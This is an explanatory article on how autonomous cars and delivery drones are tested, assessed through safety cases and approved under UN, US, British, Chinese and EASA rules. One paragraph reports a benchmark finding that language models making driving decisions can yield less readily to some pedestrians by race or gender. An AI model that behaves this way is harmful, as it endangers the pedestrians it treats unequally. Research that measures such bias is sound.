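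A test score that counts every scenario equally doesn't show how often the car would fail in service. Suppose a car fails two scenarios out of 100, one that occurs once every 10,000 miles and another that occurs once every 100 million. Fixing either failure raises the score from 98% to 99%, but fixing the common one prevents 10,000 times as many failures. To estimate risk, testers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs, which they often don't know for rare events.

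### Searching for failures

A search program can concentrate the tests on versions of a scenario that are likely to cause a failure, instead of spreading them evenly. It runs perhaps 50 random versions and scores each one, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the child. It keeps the versions that came closest to failure, alters them slightly, mixes their values and runs the new versions. After several rounds, most of the tests end in failure or come close to it.

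A detailed simulator that produces camera images is slow, while a simple one that moves boxes around a map is fast but less faithful. *SimFusion* (2026) combines both kinds in one search for dangerous cases. The researchers tested it on two driving systems, Autoware and FrenetiX, using four simulators and three scenarios. They warn that differences between simulators can change which cases look most dangerous, and that the same test may give different results when rerun, so they repeated each experiment. The detailed simulator in the Autoware tests advanced in steps of 0.15 seconds. A car at 50 km/h moves about two metres in that time, so the step size alone could matter in a close call.

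A search finds only the kind of failure that its score measures. If the score is the distance to the child, the search will not detect that the car waits two minutes at roundabouts. It may also find unrealistic failures, such as a collision with a child running as fast as an Olympic sprinter, unless the tester limits the values to plausible ones. A long search that finds nothing is better evidence that the car is free of such failures than the same number of random tests, but it is not proof.

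For some years, testers have used machine learning to make test cases. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two early examples. DeepTest altered images to imitate camera noise, and DeepRoad used a neural network to generate test images from real driving scenes. Newer generators can produce whole scenes or turn a written crash report into a scenario. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) lists both reconstruction from crash reports and generated content among the current methods for making simulation more realistic.

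Test cases generated by a language model take little effort to produce and can be more varied than a human team's list, but somebody still has to decide what the car should do in each one. If the same model writes the scenario and marks the answer, one error about the law can make both wrong. It is sensible to generate cases with the model, then check them against the written specification and have a person review a sample.

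### Simulation, track and public road

Simulated tests differ in which parts are real. In one common arrangement, the driving software runs on an ordinary computer in a virtual street. In another, the car's real computer receives simulated sensor readings, which can reveal that the computer is too slow or overheats. A real car can also drive on an empty track while its software receives data about virtual pedestrians. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the usual labels for these arrangements don't specify which parts are real, so a reader of a test report has to ask whether each part was real or simulated.

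Test results also depend on whether other vehicles in the simulation respond to what the software does. The simplest test replays a recording to the new software and compares its decisions with the old ones. But if the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recorded driver behind carries on at the old speed and runs into the car. In a responsive simulation that driver would brake, but the result then depends on how well the driver is modelled.

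*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) explains how closed-track tests combine a vehicle's real tyres, brakes and sensors with imitation road users. Dummies shaped like pedestrians, cyclists or cars ride on low robot platforms that a test vehicle can drive over without damage. Satellite and inertial equipment measures the vehicle's position to within about a centimetre, so a crew can repeat the same near miss many times.

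Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that when tests are this precise, a manufacturer could tune a system to react to the standard dummies but not to pedestrians with different clothes or builds. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, announces its procedures in advance, so manufacturers can design for them. Newer regulations for automated driving deal with this by setting requirements over a range of conditions and letting authorities retest production vehicles under conditions they choose.

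A dummy also follows its programme, so it doesn't catch the driver's eye, hesitate or turn back for a dropped glove. Hired actors and drivers behave more realistically, but they know they are in a test and have been told what to do. Waymo's trial with school buses in Austin was staged too.

Tests on public roads expose a driverless taxi to real weather and to people behaving naturally. Because testers don't control these conditions, they can't arrange a specific event, such as a child running into the road. Most test miles are easy, and a million quiet suburban miles may include very few school drop-offs.

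Safety drivers also make test results harder to interpret. When a safety driver takes over, nobody knows for certain what the car would have done, so engineers simulate the next few seconds, and any faults in the simulator affect the result. Safety drivers also don't prevent every crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

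| Setting | What it does well | How a pass can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs huge numbers of dangerous tests | The model may leave out the cause of the real failure |
| Closed track | Tests real brakes and sensors in repeatable emergencies | The developer may know the scenarios, and the other road users follow a script |
| Public road with a safety driver | Meets natural behaviour and surprises | Rare combinations may never occur, and the safety driver may hide bad decisions |

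Many developers work through the table from top to bottom, then return to simulation whenever they encounter something new on the road. Testing in this order protects the public, but passing an early test shouldn't be a reason to skip a later one.

### How a simulator earns trust

If a simulator's conditions are easier than real ones, it misses real failures and creates false confidence. If they are harsher or just unrealistic, it produces false alarms, and engineers waste weeks on faults that don't exist. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed studies that found both problems. In some, failures found in simulation carried over only partly to the physical vehicle. In others, two simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and neither matched reality.

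The direct way to check a simulator is to compare its output with real measurements, such as image brightness or the spread of traffic speeds. An indirect check runs the same software on simulated and real inputs and compares its performance. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) applies this thinking to artificial rain. A rain machine or program set to a nominal intensity may not expose the sensor to the same conditions as a real shower of that intensity, so the paper's framework works out which real rainfall the artificial rain is equivalent to.

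For a release decision, agreement about passes and failures matters more than realistic pictures. Suppose a tester runs 100 matched scenarios on a track and in simulation:

| | Car fails on track | Car passes on track |
|---|---|---|
| **Car fails in simulation** | 6 | 8 |
| **Car passes in simulation** | 4 | 82 |

The simulator and the track agree in 88 of 100 cases, but the simulator missed four of the ten real failures, and eight of the 14 failures it produced were false alarms. A useless simulator that passed every car would have agreed with the track in 90 cases. A better measure is the share of real failures that the simulator reproduced, provided there are enough real failures to make that share meaningful.

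Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality, chosen from 4,195 publications. About 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used measures of more than one type, such as sensor readings, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Even those 61 don't establish which differences change a test's result. The researchers want each simulator judged for the particular claim it is used to support. For example, accurate braking distances on dry roads are not evidence that a simulator can test how well a vehicle detects pedestrians at night.

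Learned simulators make this harder. An ordinary simulator calculates movement with written equations and draws the scene from stored shapes. A "world model" is a trained network that predicts the next sensor readings from the previous ones and the car's actions. Baidu's new simulator also generates sensor readings, and WorldGym, a research system from May 2025, used a world model to evaluate robots' control software. Such models can produce convincing streets without a team of artists. They can also make a cyclist disappear after passing behind a van, and they have had few collisions to learn from because most recorded driving is uneventful.

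*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that a learned simulator has to qualify before anyone counts its results as evidence. One check is to hold back real recordings in which a car braked or swerved, give the model the opening seconds and the same action, and see whether the simulated road users behave as the real ones did. This check doesn't cover actions that no car took in the recordings, which are the ones a tester most wants to try.

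### What counts as a pass

Avoiding a collision is necessary to pass most test scenarios, but it isn't enough. A car can avoid a collision while overtaking a cyclist with only half a metre to spare, or by never pulling away from the kerb.

Comparing the car with a modelled human driver sets a stricter pass mark, but the comparison may still start too late, as Waymo's did for the Santa Monica collision. To test what Koopman asked about, the scenario has to start earlier, and the pass mark has to include the car's speed as it passes a line of vehicles outside a school.

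So a good test has several measures. For the cyclist beside the double-parked van, they might be the passing distance, the speed while passing, the hardest braking imposed on anyone behind, and the time spent waiting. The tester should report them separately, because an average would let a smooth ride make up for a close pass. The tester should also decide what result is acceptable on each measure before seeing any results, because it is tempting to relax the standard afterwards, for example by deciding that 1.2 metres was a reasonable passing distance.

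### Detection across age and skin tone

An average can also hide higher risks to some groups. Li and colleagues tested whether eight pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in camera images, worked equally well for different groups. They hand-labelled people in 8,311 street images from four collections, producing 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone.

On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap between women and men was 1.19 points, though it grew at night, and the gap between people with darker and lighter skin was 0.44 points. The first version of the paper, which newspapers reported widely in 2023, put the skin-tone gap at 7.52 points. People still quote that figure, but the revised version has replaced it.

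The gap for children may be larger on the road than in the study. The researchers counted only people who appeared at least 50 pixels tall. To appear that tall, a 1.2-metre child has to be about a third closer to the camera than a 1.75-metre adult, so the children in the test were probably closer than the adults.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, looked at posture instead, using 194,909 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities. The eight detectors they tested were worse at finding people who stood with their legs together, kept their elbows straight or were seen from the side, as people crossing in front of a car usually are. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head, and a parked car can hide the lower body of someone stepping out from behind it. They also cite earlier work in which precision for darker-skinned people was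 2.8% lower in poor light, so a small overall gap by skin tone doesn't rule out a larger one at night.

The same study shows that the share of pedestrians a detector misses can depend heavily on a minimum score set by the engineer. The detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the car responds only to those that reach the minimum. A detector called ALFNet missed 7% of the pedestrians with no minimum, 44% with a minimum of 0.5 and 61% with a minimum of 0.75. Another detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 8% with a minimum of 0.5. Lowering the minimum finds more people but also produces more false detections, so the car may brake for people who aren't there.

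All these programs are research models that process single camera images. A driverless taxi combines many images a second, usually with lidar and radar data, so its miss rates should be much lower, but nobody can calculate them from these studies. The companies could publish the same comparison for their own systems. Waymo releases detailed crash data, but its public summary doesn't break pedestrians down by age or skin tone.

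A car that detects all pedestrians equally well may still treat them unequally. Human drivers are known to yield less readily to some pedestrians because of their race or gender. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models that make driving decisions do the same, and reports that they can. A developer who uses such a model therefore needs to test whether the car stops for people at crossings as well as whether it detects them.

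### How many miles are enough

The simplest evidence of safety is a long drive without a death, and the length required follows from a short calculation. Let *r* be the chance of a death in any one mile. If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of driving *n* miles with no deaths is:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Suppose the car is in fact only as safe as the target. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs so many miles that such a car would get through them without a death no more than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

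n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / r, or about 3 / r

The required distance without a death is about three divided by the target death rate. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2024, that distance is 250 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated a required distance of 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. The required distance grows as the death rate for human drivers falls.

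| US death rate used | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025, early estimate | 1.10 | 272 million |
| First half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives the rates for 2024 and 2025, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the last. The rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than over the whole year, so the final figure for 2026 may well be higher.

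These are minimum distances. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles rises from 250 million miles to about 395 million. Measuring the death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injury rates can be tested over shorter distances because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule requires about 4 million injury-free miles, which a large fleet can drive in weeks.

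When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, and driving hundreds of millions seemed impossible. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. In late October, its parent company's chief executive put the total above 300 million, according to 新浪汽车's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026).

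This doesn't mean Waymo has passed the test. People have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. The national rate also includes rural roads and drunk drivers, and Waymo advises against using a national average as the benchmark. The total combines miles from different places. Atlanta accounts for 8.6 million of them, which alone could rule out only a rate above about 35 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's large cities get hardly any snow, so the miles provide little or no evidence about driving in it.

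Other companies have much less evidence of safety. Even if all of the 10 million miles that Kothari reported for Tesla were driverless and nobody died, they could support only a claim of fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 25 times the human rate.

Most importantly, Waymo drove those miles after release, so they can justify continuing or expanding the service, but not the decision to start it.

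### What a software change does to the count

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk. A software update can change that risk, because the new version may have a fault that the old one lacked. Strictly speaking, the count therefore goes back to zero with each release. If each version drives 10 million miles before the next one replaces it, no version gets near 250 million.

Testers don't discard all their earlier evidence after an update, nor should they, because the brakes and sensors may be unchanged and most updates alter only a small part of the software. Logs also keep much of their value. A recording of a cyclist swerving round a van can be used to test any version of the software, so the tester can run the old and new versions through the same recordings and study the moments where they differ. This shows where the update changed the car's decisions, but not always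 whether the new decisions are better. Waymo says it judges the readiness of each software release separately and treats its crash record as a check on that process.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list describes a way to quantify the carried-over evidence. Engineers already have some confidence in the car, because nobody builds such a vehicle without taking precautions first, so the contributor and colleagues asked how much more confidence driving can add. Kalra and Paddock, by contrast, treated the car as if only its mileage were known.

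Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a new version is good, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and a 10% chance that it is bad, with 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles. The good version would have about a 90% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death, and the bad one about 30%. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that the version is bad falls from 10% to under 4%. If the engineers had started with a 50% chance that it was bad, that chance would still be 25%.

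Fifty million miles can therefore be useful, but only to people who already had good reason for confidence. The figure for that initial confidence has to come from scenario tests, simulations and the system's similarity to the previous version. An overly hopeful company can inflate this figure more easily than any other.

### When to stop

The rule of three also applies to test scenarios. If a tester runs 1,000 new scenarios and none shows a new kind of failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of the next scenario showing one is below 3 in 1,000. This works only if the tester draws the new scenarios at random from the same mix as the old ones and that mix resembles what the vehicle will meet on the road, so 1,000 variations on an easy left turn provide very little evidence about other driving.

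The tester should also set the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps testing until it gets a good week will usually get one.

Repairs also make scenarios less useful for predicting how a car will handle unfamiliar situations. When a car fails a scenario, engineers change the software until it passes, and after that a pass shows only that the repair worked. Testers therefore need a set of scenarios that the developers never see, and have to replace any that leak. Failed scenarios still belong in the regular test set, where they can show whether a later update has brought the fault back.

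### Reliability flights and simulated encounters

Aircraft testers rely more on flight hours than on miles. Under the certification criteria that the FAA adopted for several small delivery drones in 2022, the applicant must show through test flights that the aircraft is durable and reliable. The flights must include the worst combinations of conditions such as weight, wind and temperature. None may involve a crash, a loss of control, a departure from the approved area or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. Once an aircraft has begun the programme, all its flights count, so the company can't exclude those that go badly.

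The criteria leave the number of hours to a test plan, but the rule of three shows what any number can support.

| Failure-free hours | Failure rate it supports at 95% confidence | Number of 15-minute flights |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Below 1 in 50 hours | 600 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 hours | 120,000 |

The 150 hours in the first row is the American minimum for reliability flying on many conventional aircraft types, whose makers also have decades of engineering evidence. For a new drone, 150 hours would be weak evidence. Even 3,000 hours may not be enough for a busy site. Amazon wanted 469 flights a day in College Station, which at 15 minutes each would come to about 117 hours of flying a day. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that site would have a failure every eight or nine days.

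Twenty drones flying six hours a day could complete 3,000 hours in 25 days, so these tests are practical, unlike the mileage test for cars. A drone company can accept losing a few aircraft over an empty field, but a test there shows little about how the drones would behave around cranes or children.

Detect-and-avoid systems are tested mostly in simulation, because flying thousands of crewed aircraft towards a drone would be unsafe. Researchers build a statistical model of how crewed aircraft fly, often from radar recordings, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory did in the United States. They draw thousands of encounters from the model and simulate each one twice, with the avoidance system off and then on. Dividing the rate of bad outcomes with the system on by the rate with it off gives the risk ratio, which ASTM's standard limits.

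The number of encounters depends on the precision required. If the true ratio is near 0.30, the limit for near mid-air collisions with aircraft that aren't broadcasting, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / n)

Here *n* counts only the encounters that would have ended in a near mid-air collision without the system. A margin of 0.03 requires about 900 such encounters, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 8,000. If only one in ten simulated encounters is of this kind, the tester needs roughly 9,000 simulated encounters for the first margin or 80,000 for the second. A computer can run either number, so the limiting factor is the quality of the model.

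The choice of traffic can decide the result of a simulation. In the simulations by Amazon's engineers, the better avoidance method looked more than twice as good with hot-air balloons in the mix as without them. Both results are true, but a company could pick the mix that suits it. Radar also detects low-flying aircraft poorly, and those are the aircraft that delivery drones meet. Flight tests against real aircraft can check the sensors, but for safety the pilots usually keep a height difference and follow an agreed path, so their behaviour is again staged.

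Reliability flights and encounter simulations both treat failures as independent. But two Amazon drones of the same type hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other, and when one failed to avoid it, the other was likely to fail too. Flying 20 identical aircraft produces 20 times the hours of flying one, without giving 20 independent chances to discover that a crane has gone up since the last survey.

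## Judging the safety case and granting permission

When a company has finished testing, a regulator has to decide whether the results justify letting the vehicle operate among people who never agreed to be involved. A safety case connects the results to that decision. It is a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil rigs had safety cases long before cars did.

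### How to read a safety case

The top claim might be that taxis of one model, running one software version, are acceptably safe to carry passengers in six named districts at up to 65 km/h, except in snow or thick fog. Each of these conditions limits the argument, so if the company adds a motorway or replaces the software, it is making a new claim, and some of the old evidence may no longer apply.

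Sub-claims support the top claim and should together be enough to establish it. Each sub-claim rests on further sub-claims or on evidence such as test-track results, crash records and design reviews. The case should also list its assumptions, which the company takes as true without proof. Engineers often draw all this as an upside-down tree.

A reader has to check whether the evidence supports the lowest claims and whether those claims, if true, would make the higher ones true. The second check is easy to forget when every test report in the file is sound, but the argument may still have a gap.

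Safety cases can be very long. *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, suggests giving the regulator a shorter safety case report, because the full cases kept by the manufacturer and the operator may be impractical to scrutinise. This is sensible as long as the assessor can choose any claim in the report and demand all the argument and evidence behind it, since otherwise the applicant decides which weaknesses the assessor sees.

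### One branch: yielding to emergency vehicles

Suppose a company claims that its taxi yields safely to emergency vehicles. The evidence in this example is invented, but a developer might offer evidence like it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Assessor's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi detects an approaching emergency vehicle in time | In 300 track runs it detected an ambulance at 150 m on average | The siren is on | How far away was the ambulance in the worst runs? |
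| It chooses a response that clears a path | 20,000 simulated encounters | Other drivers pull over too | What does it do at a red light with an ambulance behind it? |
| It moves without endangering anyone else | Track runs with a dummy cyclist alongside | The cyclist rides straight on | What if the cyclist is pulling over as well? |
| If it gets stuck, somebody can move it quickly | Remote staff answered 95% of calls within 10 seconds | The mobile network works | How long do staff take when 50 cars call at once? |

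The average detection distance in the first row, 150 metres, is enough, but the taxi could still detect an ambulance too late in some runs. An ambulance at 80 km/h gains 13.9 metres every second on a taxi at 30 km/h. If the taxi needs eight seconds to find a space and pull in, it has to detect the ambulance at least 111 metres away. If wind or a noisy street cut the detection distance to 70 metres in one run out of twenty, the taxi would have only five seconds in those runs.

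The number of runs also matters. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. A fleet that meets 50 emergency vehicles a day could therefore still fail about once every two days.

The assessor then looks for what is missing. All four sub-claims concern an ambulance on its way somewhere, so they don't cover a fire engine that has already arrived, with a hose across the road and a police officer waving traffic onto the pavement. They also leave out a second ambulance that may follow the first just as the taxi pulls out again. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, helps by listing many hazards that a developer must either deal with or justify leaving out.

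Three more questions apply to almost any branch of a safety case. Did the tests use the software version that will carry passengers? Could one cause, such as heavy rain, make the microphones and cameras fail together? What observation in service would make the company withdraw the claim? A company that can't answer the last question probably wrote its case to get a permit and won't consult it afterwards.

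### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, with the same technical content but different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation 185 was made under a 1958 treaty whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 was made under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into domestic law.

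The global regulation was established that day with 12 parties in favour, including the United States, China and the European Union, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot come into force before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which can't be right for this regulation.

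To meet the required level of safety, the ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, quotes the January draft of the global regulation on what this means in traffic: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. The draft attached no numbers to these duties.

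The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the staff, procedures and records it uses to find and control hazards from first design until after release. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. A good audit would follow one real problem, such as a close pass reported by a test driver, to see who received the report, who decided how to respond and whether anything changed.

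To address the simulator problem, the rules also require a manufacturer to combine virtual, track and road tests, and to show that each test environment is credible for the way the manufacturer uses the results. The type approval authority may ask for demonstrations or more tests. All of this evidence goes into the safety case, which the authority reviews under Regulation 185.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, store safety data on board, and report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That reporting duty may have a gap. In April the engineering body SAE pointed out that the text required a report when an automated driving system failed to reach a safe stop, but not when it stopped successfully in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs'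 *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026). On that reading, the manufacturer might not have to report a car that stopped in a fast lane, as Apollo Go's did in Wuhan, unless somebody hit it.

Remote assistance is a larger omission. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the drafting group's list of future work includes it among the subjects that the first versions did not address. The group has three more years to fill such gaps. In October, Britain proposed considering what the ADS should do when expected remote support doesn't come.

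### Argument and audit instead of fixed pass marks

Ordinary vehicle standards set a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed, but the UN rules mostly don't. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

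The main reason for using a safety case is that a short list of tests can't represent driving. A car that stops for a dummy child at 40 km/h may still pull out in front of a fire engine, and a manufacturer that knows the test can tune the car to pass it. A single pass mark would also have to suit both a slow shuttle and a motorway taxi. Carmakers' and suppliers' associations welcomed the safety case because it leaves room for new designs. AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, broadly welcomed it too, preferring performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

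One objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer writes the claims, picks the evidence and, under the draft guidance, chooses how to define a competent and careful driver. The two driver models in the older lane-keeping regulation differed on when to brake, so a manufacturer free to choose its model could pick one that suits its car. Two honest assessors could also reach opposite decisions on the same case, which is much less likely with a stopping distance.

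Mutual recognition makes that more serious. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that once one country has approved a vehicle under Regulation 185, manufacturers can sell it in the other participating countries without further controls. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities receiving an approval, and Britain replied that it covered only the authority granting it. A company will be drawn to the authority that asks the fewest questions, and people in every other participating country will depend on its work.

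Safety cases can also miss serious hazards. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case should have identified the fire hazard but didn't. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A developer with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same mistake.

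Learned driving software makes a safety case even harder to build. At the drafting group's October meeting, Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which one trained model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Its paper listed the difficulty of seeing how such a model decides, reproducing its behaviour, and finding the root cause of a crash. A safety case for a system of separate parts can have one branch for detecting the ambulance and another for choosing a response. If one network does both, the developer has to rely mostly on test results, which makes the argument weaker.

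Using both methods is probably best. The European Union's type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles already does this by setting performance requirements and tests, and also requiring safety documentation from the manufacturer. A few dozen compulsory tests, with details the developer doesn't know in advance, would catch gross failures, and the safety case would deal with everything else. The UN rules let an authority run tests like these but don't specify what result it should require.

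### Self-certification: Zoox and the Cybercab

In the United States, no government body approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can check later. Those standards cover brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection, but *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) observes that they don't explicitly address driverless systems. A company that fits an ADS to an ordinary car can therefore satisfy every federal standard without showing that the car drives well.

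Cars with no steering wheel or pedals are harder to fit into this system because some of the standards were written for cars that have them. Two companies with such cars took different approaches in 2026.

NHTSA approved an exemption from the standards for Zoox, which Amazon owns. An applicant for this kind of exemption can, for example, show that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA has to invite public comment and can attach conditions. Federal law limits the usual commercial exemption to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, fewer than Waymo already runs. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) notes that manufacturers have long regarded the process as a roadblock, and that several bills in Congress would reform it.

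Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, without an exemption, so it has no such limit on numbers. The car is now under examination. One obvious question is how it meets the federal brake standard without a brake pedal. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that the standard required a foot control, so a car without one would need an exemption or a change in the rule. The agency has since proposed that change. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft that would remove the requirement for manual brake controls and keep the current stopping distances, with comments open until 27 July. Tesla may have a good answer, but manufacturers don't have to publish the reasoning behind their certificates.

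Zoox's route gives the public more to examine before the cars arrive in large numbers, but Tesla's is faster. The difference matters less than it seems for how the cars behave in traffic, because an exemption concerns missing equipment and neither route requires an independent assessor to agree that the car will give a cyclist enough room.

This is unlikely to change soon. Federal law requires American standards to be specific and objective, which is easier for a rule that sets a stopping distance than for one that requires a structured argument. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that would have reviewed companies' safety processes. In July it published interim guidance on commercial exemptions for comment. It has also begun updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving,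 which may include a chapter on safety cases, but it is accepting comments on which topics to cover until July 2027.

### Permits in California, Britain and China

California fills part of the federal gap by granting permission in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission, which has its own stages for pilot programs and full paid service. A developer may therefore be allowed to run an empty car but not to carry passengers in it. The stages give officials several chances to refuse, but no stage amounts to the examination of driving software that a type approval authority is supposed to carry out.

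Britain will have two layers of approval. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform the vehicle's technical approval, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to add authorisation by the transport secretary and licences for operators. In July the government still had to write much of the secondary legislation. The Act also created a separate permit for automated passenger services, and a service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. In London this is Transport for London, which gives the city a power that San Francisco lacks.

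China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN drafting group in January that the standard was based on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions. Until it takes effect, permission from city governments remains the main hurdle.

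### A delivery drone through SORA 2.5

European aviation authorities use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, to judge most drone flights beyond visual line of sight. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in 2024, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in 2025. The method scores the risk to people on the ground and the risk to other aircraft, and the two scores determine how much evidence the operator must supply.

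For example, a drone 1.5 metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, might deliver meals over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre.

The ground risk score depends on the drone's size and speed and on the population density below it. The score rises by one for each tenfold increase in density.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
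|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uninvolved (controlled area) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

This drone belongs in the middle column and scores 6. The operator can claim a one-point reduction if most people under the route are indoors, where a small drone is unlikely to hurt them, and another for a parachute that cuts the harm from a crash by about 90%. With both reductions, the final score is 4.

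An assessor should question the reductions in risk claimed for people being indoors and for the parachute. People who are indoors on a wet Tuesday morning may well be in the garden on a warm Saturday evening, when they order dinner. A parachute that works from 100 metres may not open in time when the drone is hovering at 10 metres to lower a bag.

**Air risk.** The classes run from *a*, where a drone should almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to *d*, which includes controlled airspace around airports. Below 500 ft in uncontrolled airspace, a rural route starts in class *b* and an urban one in class *c*. The suburban drone is therefore in class *c*, and its means of avoiding other aircraft must leave no more than 33% of the near collisions that would otherwise happen (a risk ratio of 0.33). In class *b* the limit is 0.66. An operator can argue for a lower class by showing that the local airspace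 is quieter than usual or by flying only at certain hours.

**Level of evidence.** The two scores give an assurance level, which SORA calls a SAIL, from I to VI.

| Final ground score | Air class a | Air class b | Air class c | Air class d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

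The meal drone is at level IV. The parachute hasn't lowered the level so far, because the table also gives level IV for a ground score of 5 in class *c*. It will help only if the operator can also reduce the air risk to class *b*, which would bring the level to III.

The level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover things such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and the drone's design. At the lower levels, the operator's own declaration is often enough. At level IV, EASA must verify the design, and levels V and VI require a full type certificate like that of a crewed aircraft.

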